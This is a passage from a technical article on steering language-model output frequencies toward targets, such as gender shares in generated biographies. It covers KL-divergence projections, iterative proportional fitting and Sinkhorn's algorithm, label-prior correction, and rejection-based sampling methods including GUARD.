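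If the list contains a feature for women and another for everyone else, one of them is redundant. Adding 1 to both values of $\lambda$ multiplies every weight by the same number, which $Z$ then cancels, so many choices of $\lambda$ give the same distribution. This is harmless, although a solver may drift among those choices. Leaving out one category removes the redundancy.

Errors in the estimate of $\lambda$ affect the final frequencies. With one category, the share that results from an estimated $\lambda$ has a standard error of about

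$$\frac{t(1-t)}{\sqrt{N\,b(1-b)}}.$$

For the biographies, a sample of 1,000 gives 3 percentage points, and getting down to 1 point takes about 9,100 texts.

The same sample can help to predict other properties of the closest distribution, such as how many of its biographies are about scientists, before anyone trains a model. Because the weights are unequal, the sample contains less information than an equally large one drawn directly from the closest distribution. The usual measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*,

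$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j w_j\big)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

In the biography example it is 27% of $N$, so 1,000 weighted texts are about as informative as 274 direct draws. This is a rule of thumb, since the true loss depends on which property is measured. The table gives the values for a target of 50% and different base frequencies.

| Base frequency | λ | KL divergence in nats | Effective sample size from 1,000 texts |
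|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1.52 | 0.26 | 590 |
| 7.4% | 2.53 | 0.65 | 274 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 1.61 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 2.76 | 4 |

With a base frequency of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 contains one example of the category on average. If it contains exactly one, that text must represent half of all outputs. The sample also has a 37% chance of containing no examples. No set of weights can then give the category 50%, so the sample problem has no solution. In that case $g$ has no maximum at any finite $\lambda$, although the true $\lambda$ is finite.

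In general, Smith and colleagues require the targets to lie strictly inside the region spanned by the feature values in the sample, which one can check before running a solver. A large enough sample will satisfy this condition if the true problem has a finite solution, but adding features makes it harder to meet. In one of their simulations, the estimate did not exist with more than about 30 constraints.

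### The case for KL divergence

For exclusive categories, a whole family of distances leads to Jeffrey's rule, a result that *Lüders' and quantum Jeffrey's rules as entropic projections* (2014) attributes to Diaconis and Zabell. These distances are the *f-divergences*, which average some strictly convex function of the ratio $p(x)/a(x)$ over texts from the base model. KL divergence belongs to this family with the two distributions in either order. To meet the target, the ratio must average $t_k/b_k$ within category $k$. With that average fixed, the convex function has its lowest average when the ratio is the same for every text in the category.

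Other distances can give much worse results. Minimising the sum of squared differences, $\sum_x(p(x)-a(x))^2$, would add the same amount of probability to every possible text about a woman. Nearly all such texts are very unlikely under the base model, so most of the added probability would go to gibberish that counts as a biography of a woman.

Different f-divergences give different closest distributions when categories overlap or features are numerical. Suppose 20% of biographies are about women and, independently, 20% are about scientists, and both targets are 50%. The table shows the share of scientists among women and among men under three f-divergences. It also shows the share of unclear lawyer stories when the average score must be 0.

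| Distance minimised | Scientists among women | Scientists among men | Unclear lawyer stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, for comparison | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| KL divergence, new distribution first | 50% | 50% | 12.2% |
| KL divergence, base model first | 68% | 32% | 10% |
| Chi-squared, which averages $(p(x)/a(x)-1)^2$ | 32% | 68% | 14.8% |

With the new distribution first, the factors for "woman" and "scientist" multiply, so two unconnected attributes stay unconnected. The other two distances create a link between gender and profession that neither the base model nor the targets contained. This is a strong argument for the usual choice of putting the new distribution first, since the method is supposed to leave everything else unchanged. The lawyer stories are a partial counterexample, because putting the base model first leaves the share of unclear stories unchanged, but anyone who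 cares about that share can add a target for it.

Another argument comes from the study of rare events. Suppose someone draws lawyer stories from the base model in batches and keeps only the batches with equal numbers of women and men. In batches of two, 3.7% of the remaining stories are unclear. In batches of ten, 11.3% are, and the figure approaches 12.2%, the share under the closest distribution, as the batches grow. The general result is called the *conditional limit theorem* or the Gibbs conditioning principle. *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory* (2022) states that, for convex constraints that satisfy a mild regularity condition, the distribution of a single draw from a batch that meets the constraint converges to the closest distribution as the batch grows.

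The reason is Sanov's theorem. The chance that $n$ outputs of the base model have the frequencies of another distribution $q$ is roughly $e^{-n\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,a)}$. In a large batch, every distribution that meets the target is unlikely, but the one with the lowest KL divergence is far more likely than the rest. For exclusive categories, the batch doesn't need to be large. If exactly half of the biographies in a batch are about women, a biography picked at random is about a woman with probability 0.5, and the biographies of women are still ordinary draws from the base model's biographies of women.

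The closest distribution is thus what the base model produces when it happens to meet the target. Sampling from the base model until this happens is impractical, because a batch of 100 biographies contains exactly 50 women with a probability of about $e^{-67}$.

The theorem applies to a few outputs taken from a large batch, which behave like independent draws from the closest distribution. *Gibbs conditioning extended, Boltzmann conditioning introduced* states it this way. *Entropy, concentration, and learning* (2024) describes the outputs in such a batch without that restriction, but the description does not hold for the whole batch. A batch of 100 biographies that meets the target exactly has 50 about women, while 100 independent draws would typically miss that number by about five.

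An exact target can also be impossible for a finite batch, since exactly half of 101 biographies cannot be about women. *Deviations bounds and conditional principles for thin sets* handles such constraints by widening them slightly, letting the batch grow, and then narrowing them again. *Gibbs principle with infinitely many constraints* (2024) proves a version for linear constraints, which include target frequencies.

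The theorem's most important condition is that the draws are independent. *The Polya Urn* studies an urn in which drawing a colour changes the chance of drawing it again. Conditioning then leads to a different distribution, which minimises a different divergence, and the Pythagorean identity no longer holds. Separate requests to a language model give independent outputs, so the theorem applies to them, but it does not apply directly to ten stories written one after another in the same conversation, because each story can influence the next.

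## Meeting several sets of frequencies at once: iterative proportional fitting and Sinkhorn's algorithm

A biography has both a gender and a field, and someone may have targets for both. Correcting only the gender frequencies also changes the field frequencies. Suppose people in sport make up 10% of the women and 20% of the men in the base model's biographies (both shares are invented). If 7.4% of the biographies are about women, 19.3% of all biographies are about people in sport. If we raise the share of women to 50% and keep the proportions within each gender, the share of people in sport drops to 15%.

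To keep sport at 19.3%, we can make it a second target. *Iterative proportional fitting* finds the closest distribution that meets both targets. It works on a table with a row for each gender and a column for each field, where each cell holds the share of outputs with that combination. The row totals are the frequencies of each gender across all fields, called the *marginal* of gender, and the column totals are the marginal of field.

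### The algorithm on two attributes

Let $r_i$ be the target for row $i$ and $c_j$ the target for column $j$. Starting from the base model's table, the algorithm repeats two operations:

1. Multiply every cell in row $i$ by $r_i$ divided by the row's current total.
2. Multiply every cell in column $j$ by $c_j$ divided by the column's current total.

Correcting the columns usually disturbs the rows again, but by less than before. The algorithm stops when all the totals are close enough to their targets. For the biographies, it goes as follows:

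| Table | Women | Sport, overall | Sport among women | Sport among men | Divergence of the final table from this one, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.4% | 19.3% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 0.654 |
| After rescaling by gender | 50.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 0.0068 |
| After rescaling by field | 49.2% | 19.3% | 13.1% | 25.3% | 0.00014 |
| By gender again | 50.0% | 19.2% | 13.1% | 25.3% | 0.000003 |
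| By field again | 50.0% | 19.3% | 13.1% | 25.4% | under 0.000001 |

Each text's weight is its cell's final share divided by the cell's base share. The weight is 8.87 for women in sport, 6.52 for other women, 0.69 for men in sport and 0.50 for other men. Texts within a cell keep their old proportions, for the same reason as with one set of categories, so only the table needs to be computed.

Kojadinovic and Martini trace iterative proportional fitting to Kruithof, who used it in 1937 to calculate telephone traffic. Other fields later rediscovered it independently. With two marginals, it is also called *Sinkhorn's algorithm*.

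Adding the sport target raises the KL divergence only slightly, from 0.647 to 0.654 nats, but it also raises sport's share of the biographies within each gender. Women, who appear in sport less often, have become more common, so the shares within each gender must rise to keep the overall share at 19.3%. We can't keep the overall share at 19.3% and also keep sport at 10% of women's biographies and 20% of men's, because with equal numbers of women and men the overall share would be 15%.

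Someone who regards the gap between women and men as a stereotype may want neither. They could instead set sport to 19.3% within each gender, which determines the targets for all four cells. Because the cells are exclusive categories, one division per cell is enough.

| Targets | Sport, overall | Sport among women | Sport among men | KL divergence from the base model, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
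| 50% women | 15.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 0.647 |
| 50% women, 19.3% sport overall | 19.3% | 13.1% | 25.4% | 0.654 |
| 50% women, 19.3% sport in each gender | 19.3% | 19.3% | 19.3% | 0.667 |

All three distributions are about equally close to the base model, so the divergence gives little reason to prefer one. The choice depends on which frequencies matter to the biographies' readers.

### Why the rescaling converges

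Each rescaling is itself a closest-distribution step. Multiplying the rows by target over current total is Jeffrey's rule, applied to the current table instead of the base model. Among all tables with the right row totals, it therefore gives the one closest to the table before it. The Pythagorean identity then holds for any table $c$ that meets all the targets:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(c\,\|\,\text{before})=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(c\,\|\,\text{after})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{after}\,\|\,\text{before}).$$

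By the chain rule, the last term is the KL divergence of the target marginal from the current one. Each rescaling therefore reduces the table's distance from the solution by exactly the error it corrects. When the field rescaling moved sport from 15% to 19.3%, it corrected an error of 0.0066 nats, and the distance to the final table fell from 0.0068 to 0.00014.

The distance starts at 0.654 nats and can never become negative, so the corrections add up to at most 0.654 nats, however many steps are run. They must therefore shrink to zero, which means the marginals approach their targets. At every step, the table is the base table multiplied by one factor per row and one per column, so it has the exponential form. A distribution that has this form and meets the targets is the closest one. Csiszar's 1975 paper proves the general case, for finite tables and any list of linear constraints that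 some distribution can meet at a finite divergence from the starting distribution.

The same argument limits how many rescalings the algorithm can need. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *LinSATNet*, built a neural-network layer that enforces several sets of marginals, and proved that the number of rescalings grows at most in proportion to the number of sets and to the inverse of the error allowed. For the biographies, the argument guarantees that even in the worst case the error falls below 0.001 nats at some point in the first 654 rescalings, and the algorithm reached that level after two.

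The actual speed of convergence depends on how strongly the attributes are linked. In a table with two rows and two columns, each rescaling near the end multiplies the remaining divergence by the square of the correlation between the two attributes. The correlation here is −0.155, so each rescaling removes about 98% of the remaining divergence. With a correlation of 0.95, it would remove only about 10%, but this is still manageable because rescaling a small table takes almost no time.

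### More than two attributes

The same argument holds for more than two marginals. With gender, field and nationality, the algorithm rescales to match each target in turn, then repeats the cycle. A target can also be joint, such as a full table of gender by field. In *Categorical Distributions of Maximum Entropy under Marginal Constraints*, Loukas and Chung (2022) work through an example with three yes/no features and targets for every pair. They start with eight equal cells. One cell starts 16% away from its final value and is within 3% after one cycle. Their convergence proof covers only this uniform start, which corresponds to Jaynes's rule. Proving convergence from a base model requires Csiszar's more general result. The order of the targets can affect how fast the algorithm converges, but not the result.

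The size of the table is a bigger problem than the number of cycles. Ten attributes with four categories each make about a million cells, and no sample of practical size would show how common each one is. Working directly on the sample avoids the table. Every sampled text starts with the same weight, and the algorithm rescales the weights of all texts about women, then those of all texts about sport, and so on. Survey statisticians call this *raking* and use it to make a sample of respondents match the census. Raking gives the same answer as maximising the dual function on that sample, with the same sampling error.

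### What the rescaling preserves

In the base model, the odds of sport are 0.10 to 0.90, or 0.111, among women and 0.20 to 0.80, or 0.25, among men. Their ratio, called the *odds ratio*, is 0.44. Multiplying a row or column by a factor changes two of the four cells, and the factor cancels out of the odds ratio. The ratio is therefore still 0.44 under the final distribution, where the odds are 0.151 and 0.340.

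In larger tables the algorithm preserves the odds ratio for every pair of rows and pair of columns. Kojadinovic and Martini use this to separate a table's marginals from the dependence between its attributes, so that each can be studied on its own. The final table has the target marginals and the base model's dependence. If the base model had written about women 30% of the time instead of 7.4%, with the same odds ratio, the same two targets would have led to the same final table.

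In this precise sense, the method leaves the rest of the model's behaviour alone. But the odds ratio is only one measure of association, and others do change. The gap in sport between men and women grows from 10 to 12.3 percentage points, so by that measure the stereotype has become slightly stronger. The method also preserves harmful and useful associations alike, unless a joint target changes them.

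### Empty cells and contradictory targets

Rescaling can't fill an empty cell. Loukas and Chung call a combination that is empty for logical reasons, such as biologically male and pregnant, a *structural zero*, and the algorithm handles these without special treatment. A *sampling zero* is a combination that the base model produces but that is missing from the sample by chance, and it distorts the fit. For example, a sample of 100 base-model biographies has a 48% chance of containing no women in sport, compared with 0.06% for a sample of 1,000. Fitting the two targets to a sample with no women in sport gives them no weight, so 38.5% of the men's biographies have to be about sport.

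Empty cells can also make the targets impossible to meet. Kojadinovic and Martini restate an exact test for two marginals, which checks every set of rows and set of columns that cross only in empty cells. The rows' combined target must not exceed that of the remaining columns, because those columns have to hold everything in the rows. For example, if the sample has no women in sport and the target is 50% women, the target share of biographies about something other than sport must be at least 50%.

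A target of 60% sport fails this test. The algorithm ends up alternating forever between a table with 50% women and 50% sport and another with 40% women and 60% sport, each meeting only one of the two targets. With a target of exactly 50% sport, a solution exists, but it leaves no men outside sport. The algorithm approaches this solution slowly, and no finite factors produce it exactly.

If every cell of the base table is positive, separate targets for gender and field can never conflict. Aw and Sidajaya (2026) point out in *Schrödinger Bridges via the Hacking of Bayesian Priors* that multiplying the two sets of targets together gives a table that meets both. Joint targets can conflict. For example, if a table of gender by field from one survey has 40% of people in science, and a table of field by nationality from another has 35%, no distribution can match both. Targets that all come from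 a single dataset avoid this, because the dataset itself meets them.

A program therefore needs to limit the number of cycles and check every marginal at the end. If the check fails, more cycles won't help, and someone has to decide which target to drop or loosen.

### Other ways to find the factors

Darroch and Ratcliff published *generalised iterative scaling* in 1972. It updates all the factors at once. Each feature must be non-negative, and the features must add up to the same constant $C$ for every text, which one can arrange by adding a filler feature. The update is

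$$\lambda_i\;\leftarrow\;\lambda_i+\frac1C\log\frac{t_i}{\text{current average of }\phi_i}.$$

With one set of exclusive categories, $C$ is 1 and a single update solves the problem. With gender and field together, every biography belongs to one category of each, so $C$ is 2 and each update applies only the square root of the full correction. These smaller corrections make progress slower. The first update raises the share of women from 7.4% to 22.0%, whereas the first update of iterative proportional fitting raised it to 50%. After eight updates the shares are 49.6% women and 19.0% sport. The method's advantage is that it also accepts numerical features, such as the number of times a word occurs, for which a single exact rescaling usually has no formula.

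Newton's method maximizes the dual function $g(\lambda)$. At each step, it divides the gap between the targets and the current averages by the covariance matrix of the features, which describes how strongly each $\lambda$ affects each average. Near the solution, each step roughly doubles the number of correct digits. Farther away, a full step can overshoot badly. Starting from the base model, the first Newton step for the biographies gives 97.6% women, and the next gives almost none. Because $g$ is concave, a solver can prevent this by shortening any step that fails to increase $g$.

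Redundant targets cause another problem for Newton's method, as Loukas and Chung note, because they make the covariance matrix impossible to invert. Features that never occur because of structural zeros have the same effect. Iterative proportional fitting avoids this problem because it never computes a covariance. It also maximises the dual function, but over one attribute's factors at a time. It is the easiest choice for targets on a few sets of categories, while Newton's method is better for numerical features or strongly correlated ones.

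### One target for a mix of prompts

The same algorithm computes the closest distribution for a pooled constraint. The rows are now prompts, and the columns are response categories. Each row total is the share of requests that use that prompt, which the model can't change. The column totals are the pooled targets.

Suppose half of the requests are for a story about a lawyer and half are for a story about a teacher. The base model makes 18% of the lawyers and 60% of the teachers women (the teacher figure is invented), so 39% of all the characters are women. The pooled target is 50%. Below, one cycle means rescaling the columns and then the rows, and the divergence is the average over the two prompts.

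| | Women among lawyers | Women among teachers | Women, pooled | Average KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18.0% | 60.0% | 39.0% | 0 |
| After one cycle | 25.6% | 70.1% | 47.8% | 0.020 |
| After two cycles | 27.2% | 71.9% | 49.6% | 0.028 |
| After three cycles | 27.6% | 72.2% | 49.9% | 0.030 |
| Closest distribution with 50% pooled | 27.7% | 72.3% | 50.0% | 0.031 |
| 50% for each prompt separately | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.142 |

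The pooled solution multiplies the odds of a woman by the same factor, 1.74, for both prompts. This follows from the exponential form. Each column's factor is the same in every row, and each row's own factor only makes its probabilities add up to the right total.

The pooled solution is much closer to the base model than the solution with parity for each prompt, but it moves the teachers away from parity, from 60% women to 72%. This shift adds more divergence than moving them to 50% would (0.033 nats against 0.020). The total is still smaller because the lawyers then need to move much less (0.028 nats instead of 0.263). That is fine for a publisher who cares only about the total, but a teacher who asks for stories about teachers gets a more skewed set than before. Minimising the divergence does not prevent this, so anyone who objects to it needs targets for individual prompts.

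### New prompts and a different mix

After the calculation, we need to store only the column factors. For a new prompt, we multiply the base probability of each category by its stored factor and divide by the sum of the results, with no further fitting. If the base model makes 90% of nurses women, the odds factor of 1.74 raises that to 94%. The response to one request doesn't depend on other users' requests.

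The stored factors are right only for the mix of prompts used to compute them. With three requests about lawyers for every one about a teacher, the factor of 1.74 gives 38.8% women overall. Recomputing the factor for this mix gives 2.97, which makes 39.4% of the lawyers and 81.7% of the teachers women. So the teacher in a requested story is a woman 72% of the time with the original mix and 82% with the new one, whereas under a per-prompt constraint this probability wouldn't depend on what other people ask for.

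Even with the right mix, the target holds only on average, not in each batch. Kool, Maddison and Mnih (2021) had the same problem in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation with Balanced Assignments for Mixtures of Experts*, where they used Sinkhorn's algorithm to spread inputs evenly over the parts of a neural network. Their table had a row for each input and a column for each part, like the table of prompts and categories. Balancing the probabilities made the random assignments more even, but not perfectly even. They also tried sampling balanced assignments directly, which requires choosing them together for the whole batch.

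### The connection to optimal transport

*Optimal transport* is the problem of moving goods from sources to destinations as cheaply as possible, when the amount leaving each source and the amount reaching each destination are fixed. Its *entropic* version adds a term that rewards spreading the goods out:

$$\min_p\;\sum_{i,j}p_{ij}\,\text{cost}_{ij}+\varepsilon\sum_{i,j}p_{ij}\log p_{ij}.$$

Sinkhorn's algorithm solves the entropic transport problem, which minimizes the total transport cost minus $\varepsilon$ times the entropy of the table. If the cost of a cell is minus the logarithm of its base probability and $\varepsilon$ is 1, this quantity is the KL divergence from the base table, so the closest distribution that meets the targets solves an entropic transport problem. Physicists know the same problem as the *Schrödinger bridge*, as Aw and Sidajaya explain. In economics, Hur and Liang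 (2024) use the entropy term in *A Convexified Matching Approach to Imputation and Individualized Inference* to match people who received a treatment with people who didn't. The term spreads the matching weights and allows fast matrix scaling.

A softmax turns a model's scores into probabilities separately for each row. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Contextual Relations* (2026) contrasts this with Sinkhorn's algorithm, which enforces the row and column totals together. A language model's ordinary output already has fixed row totals, and a pooled constraint also fixes the column totals.

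The value of $\varepsilon$ strongly affects the generated text. Without the entropy term, the optimal way to get 50% women from the two story prompts is to make every lawyer a man and every teacher a woman. This meets the pooled target exactly but removes all gender variety within each prompt.

### Uses on language models

Most published uses on language models concern classification, where the model picks one of a few labels and its probability for each label is easy to read. In *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023) asked Google's language model FlanT5 to classify texts by choosing between words such as "good" and "bad". Some words are more likely than others whatever the text, which biases the labels. Their method, *prior matching*, multiplies each label's probability by a stored factor, chosen so that the label's average probability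 over all the texts equals its target share. This is the pooled constraint, with each text as a prompt. They found the factors by direct search rather than alternate rescaling, but the factors had to meet the same conditions.

On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the average accuracy over many prompts and label words rose from 45.2% to 78.5%. The best possible factors, chosen using the correct answers, gave 79.4%. Liusie and colleagues also tried dividing each label's probability by its probability for an empty input, a shortcut that needs no texts, and reached 75.2%.

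Another shortcut is to divide once by the average probability of each label and then normalise. *On Partial Prototype Collapse in the DINO Family of Self-Supervised Methods* (2024) shows that a correction of this kind, used in training image models, amounts to one iteration of Sinkhorn's algorithm, except that it uses a moving average instead of the current batch. In the example with lawyers and teachers, one cycle gives 47.8% women instead of the stated 50%, though that may be good enough for choosing a label.

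Jia, Reiter and colleagues (2021), in *When in Doubt*, also stop early. They place one uncertain prediction in a table with many confident ones, alternate between normalising the columns and the rows using the class frequencies from the training data, and keep only the adjusted version of the uncertain prediction. On a task with 10,331 possible types, the F1 score (a combined measure of false positives and misses, here based on averages over the examples) rose from 32.0 to 33.7 for one classifier and from 40.2 to 40.8 for a stronger one. A few cycles worked best. They wanted to settle doubtful cases, so they didn't need to meet the frequencies exactly.

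*OTTER* (Shin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses optimal transport without the entropy term, so each input gets a single label and the labels match the target shares. The paper applies this to multiple-choice questions, where language models tend to favour certain answer letters. Setting equal targets for A, B, C and D raised Llama-2-7b's accuracy on a set of science questions from 36.0% to 45.5%. For larger models the gain was often less than one percentage point.

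Shin and colleagues also tested a variant called R-OTTER, which learns one factor per class from a separate set of inputs and applies the stored factors to new ones. They describe it as still improving on the unadjusted model, but it was more accurate on only nine of 17 image datasets and slightly to clearly less accurate on the other eight. The full method, which uses all the inputs together, improved accuracy on all 17. Factors that work on one set of inputs thus don't always work on another, even when the task is the same.

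This way of fixing label shares came from work on images. *Low-shot learning with large-scale diffusion* (2017) used Sinkhorn's algorithm to give each picture one label while matching known class frequencies. *Sinkhorn Label Allocation* (2021) put upper limits on the class shares when a classifier labelled its own training data. Given only 40 correctly labelled pictures, the classifier had an error rate of 5.2% with those limits and 9.7% without them.

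These results all measure accuracy on tasks with right answers. They are good evidence that the factors are easy to compute and can correct a skew in label probabilities, but they don't test whether a model still writes well. Khalifa and colleagues computed closest distributions over complete texts with several targets at once, but they fitted $\lambda$ with gradient descent. No published work seems to apply alternate rescaling itself to complete generated texts yet. The mathematics is the same for texts as for labels, but in practice we can list all of a classifier's label probabilities and multiply them directly, which we can't do for all the stories a language model could write.

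## Imposing the frequencies at sampling time, without retraining

The weights are 6.76 for biographies of women and 0.54 for all others. They are not enough to generate new biographies with the right probabilities, because they apply only to complete texts and a language model writes one token at a time. When the model has written only "The", the final weight could still be either.

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap. With a base model, we can both compute the probability of any text and generate texts, but with a reweighted model, we can only compute the probabilities. The simplest solutions sample complete drafts from the base model and then choose among them.

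### Rejection sampling

In rejection sampling, the base model writes a draft $x$, and the sampler keeps it with probability

$$\frac{w(x)}{w_{\max}},$$

where $w(x)$ is the draft's weight and $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight of any text. If the sampler discards the draft, the model writes another. The kept texts follow the closest distribution exactly, because the chance of drawing and keeping a text is proportional to $a(x)\,w(x)$.

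Biographies of women have the largest weight, so the sampler keeps all of them. It keeps biographies of men with probability $0.54/6.76$, or 8%. Out of 1,000 drafts, 74 are about women and 926 are about men, and the sampler keeps about 74 of the biographies of men. Half of the kept biographies are therefore about women, and the sampler keeps one draft in 6.8.

On average, each output takes $w_{\max}$ drafts. For exclusive categories, $w_{\max}$ is the largest ratio of a target frequency to a base frequency. Raising a category from 0.1% to 50% takes 500 drafts per output, but raising it from 0.1% to 1% takes ten. KL divergence is a poor guide to the number of drafts because it averages over all outputs, while the number of drafts depends on the largest weight.

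The sampler can often discard a draft before the model finishes it. The labelling rule that Smith and colleagues used for their children's stories needs only the first two sentences. With targets of 45% women, 45% men and 10% unclear, their lawyer stories take 2.5 drafts per output. If a story has ten sentences and the sampler discards rejected drafts after two, the model generates about 1.3 stories' worth of text per output.

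Rejection sampling is only as accurate as the weights. If the true base frequency of women were 6% instead of 7.4%, the same rule would give 44% women. The sampler also leaves existing labelling errors in place, but it does not add new ones.

### Drawing the category first

We can avoid computing weights by flipping a fair coin to choose "woman" or "man" and then drawing drafts until one matches the choice. The result is again the closest distribution, because the coin sets the frequencies and the texts within each category are ordinary draws from the base model. This method doesn't require measuring the base frequency, which is useful for a chatbot that receives new prompts.

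The average number of drafts per output is slightly higher, at 7.3. A request for a man's biography takes 1.1 drafts on average and a request for a woman's takes 13.5, and one in twenty requests for a woman's biography takes more than 39. Limiting the number of drafts would bias the result. If the sampler stopped after 20 drafts and returned a man's biography instead, only 39% of the biographies would be about women.

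For a batch of 100 biographies, we can instead generate drafts one at a time and keep the first 50 about women and the first 50 about men. This takes about as much computation as rejection sampling and produces exactly 50 women, which independent draws rarely do.

With several attributes, the sampler has to draw a combination, such as "woman in sport", from the table that iterative proportional fitting produces. The average number of drafts needed is the sum of the weights of all the combinations, which is 16.6 for the earlier table of gender and sport, compared with 8.9 for rejection sampling. Numerical features have no categories to draw, so they need one of the other methods.

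### Resampling from a weighted pool

Another method draws a preset number of texts from the base model, then picks one with probability proportional to its weight. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) describe this in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* as a way to get approximate samples. We don't need to know the largest possible weight to use it.

However, small pools give biased results, because a pool of ten biographies has a 46% chance of containing no women. The share of women averages only 34% with pools of ten and about 48% with pools of 100. Rejection sampling is more accurate here and takes less compute.

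Taking many outputs from the same large pool takes less compute but repeats some texts. A pool of 1,000 contains about 74 biographies of women. If we pick 50 times at random from those 74, with replacement, we get only about 37 distinct biographies.

### Quasi-rejection sampling

Rejection sampling can also start from a *proposal*, a different model that already produces the wanted texts more often. The sampler must then compare each text's probability under the closest distribution, $p(x)$, with its probability under the proposal, $q(x)$. The largest value of $p(x)/q(x)$ determines how many texts the sampler must draw, on average, for each one it accepts. For a neural network, this value is usually unknown and may be infinite.

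Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, solve this by choosing a finite threshold $\beta$ and keeping each draft with probability

$$\min\!\left(1,\frac{p(x)}{\beta\,q(x)}\right).$$

This method is called *quasi-rejection sampling*. If $\beta$ is at least as large as every ratio, it is ordinary rejection sampling and the result is exact. A smaller $\beta$ keeps more drafts, but texts whose ratio exceeds $\beta$ appear too rarely.

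In the biographies example, with the base model as the proposal, matching the target exactly requires $\beta=6.76$. Halving $\beta$ raises the chance of keeping a man's biography from 8% to 16%. This reduces the average number of drafts per kept biography from 6.8 to 4.5, but also lowers the share of women from a half to a third.

The method's main advantage is that we can estimate its error in advance from a sample of the proposal's texts. Eikema and colleagues measure the error by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of texts. They prove that this distance is at most the probability that a text from the closest distribution has a ratio above $\beta$. The bound can be loose (with the halved $\beta$ it is 0.5, while the true distance is 0.17), so they also estimate the distance directly.

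In one experiment, they wanted every biography to be about a scientist and half to be about women. Only 0.14% of the base model's biographies were about women scientists. As their proposal, they used a model that Khalifa and colleagues had trained towards the same targets. It wrote about scientists 69.0% of the time and about women 27.3%.

| Share of drafts kept | Scientists | Women |
|---|---|---|
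| All (the proposal itself) | 69.0% | 27.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 99.7% | 44.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.8% | 49.5% |

Keeping one draft in ten gives a large improvement for little extra computation, although the total variation distance from the closest distribution was still 0.27. Keeping one in 1,000 is harder to justify, because ordinary rejection sampling from the base model would be exact and, by the reported frequencies, would need only about $0.5/0.0014$, or 357, drafts per output. The trained proposal is therefore worth using for moderate accuracy, but not for the last few percentage points.

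The error estimates can also miss some of the error. Eikema and colleagues computed them from a million texts sampled from the proposal, so a kind of text that the proposal almost never produces can be missing from both the output and the estimate.

Independent Metropolis–Hastings is an older alternative. It moves repeatedly from one text to another, accepting or refusing each move according to the ratios, and it approaches the target distribution as the number of moves grows. Kim and colleagues compared the two methods using a deliberately poor proposal. To halve the divergence from the target, quasi-rejection sampling took 1.36 times as many drafts as simple filtering, and Metropolis–Hastings took ten times as many. (They measured only where one required word appeared in the text, so the full divergence could behave differently.)

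### Strict constraints and GUARD

Kim and colleagues study strict, or pointwise, constraints, such as a requirement that every text contain the word "amazing". They argue that training alone cannot reach the closest distribution, partly because fine-tuning never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so a forbidden text always remains possible.

The second reason is a theorem that, for some language models and some efficiently checkable constraints, no efficient model that writes token by token can have the required distribution. A model is efficient here if the time it takes to compute each next-token probability grows at most polynomially with the length of the text so far, and checking a constraint is efficient in the same sense. The theorem assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

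The proof uses a model that writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a constraint that accepts only correct solutions. A model with the required distribution would write only puzzles that have a solution. We could therefore test whether a puzzle is solvable by checking if the model gives it a positive probability. That would be an efficient method for a problem that is thought to have none.

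This worst-case result doesn't rule out an exact model for the word "amazing" or for biographies of women, and it doesn't limit how close an approximation can get. Kim and colleagues suspect that an exact model is impossible for simple word constraints too, but they say they have no proof.

Their method, GUARD, trains a proposal $a'$ to approximate the ideal distribution $g$, then draws from the proposal until a text passes. The filter guarantees the constraint, but the resulting distribution $g'$ may still differ from $g$ because the proposal prefers some passing texts over others. These quantities are linked by

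$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g\,\|\,a')=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g\,\|\,g')-\log(\text{share of drafts that pass}).$$

The two terms on the right are non-negative, so training the proposal to lower the left-hand side limits both the remaining error and the computation needed for sampling.

In the "amazing" experiment, the base model, Gemma-2B, wrote texts of 30 tokens. GUARD raised the share of passing drafts from 0.23% to 41.6%, so each output took 2.4 drafts on average instead of 435. In another experiment, GPT-2 had to end stories with a very positive sentence after a sad opening, and GUARD raised the share of passing drafts from 0.5% to 30.6%.

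Prompting the model to include "amazing" also made more drafts pass, but the word then tended to appear near the start and the texts were less varied. GUARD's texts were closer to the ideal in both respects. The remaining divergence in the "amazing" experiment was still 0.63 nats, about as large as the divergence from raising the share of women from 7.4% to 50%, although Kim and colleagues call GUARD's distortion minimal.

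Training GUARD for the "amazing" experiment used 800,000 drafts, enough for ordinary rejection sampling to produce about 1,840 exact outputs. For anyone who needs fewer outputs than roughly that number, GUARD needs more drafts and is less accurate.

GUARD enforces strict constraints, not target frequencies, but it can meet target frequencies if we first draw each output's category at random at those frequencies. For example, a coin flip chooses the gender for each biography, and GUARD then enforces that gender as a strict constraint.

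### Reweighting one token at a time

We could avoid discarding drafts altogether if we knew the closest distribution's probability for each next token. Let $h(s)$ be the average final weight of the base model's texts that begin with $s$. The closest distribution's probability for the opening $s$ is the sum of $a(x)\,w(x)$ over all texts $x$ that begin that way, which equals $a(s)\,h(s)$. Dividing this probability for the opening with one more token $v$ by the probability without it gives

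$$p(v\mid s)=a(v\mid s)\,\frac{h(sv)}{h(s)}.$$

We therefore multiply each token's probability by the expected final weight $h$ after that token and divide by $h$ before it. Over a whole text, the intermediate values of $h$ cancel, leaving the text's base probability times its weight, so the rule is exact. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025) derive the same rule for a classifier's score in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*.

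Suppose the first token of a biography is "He", "She" or "The", with the made-up probabilities below. Suppose also that "He" always starts a biography of a man and "She" always starts one of a woman. Before the first token, the expected weight is 1.

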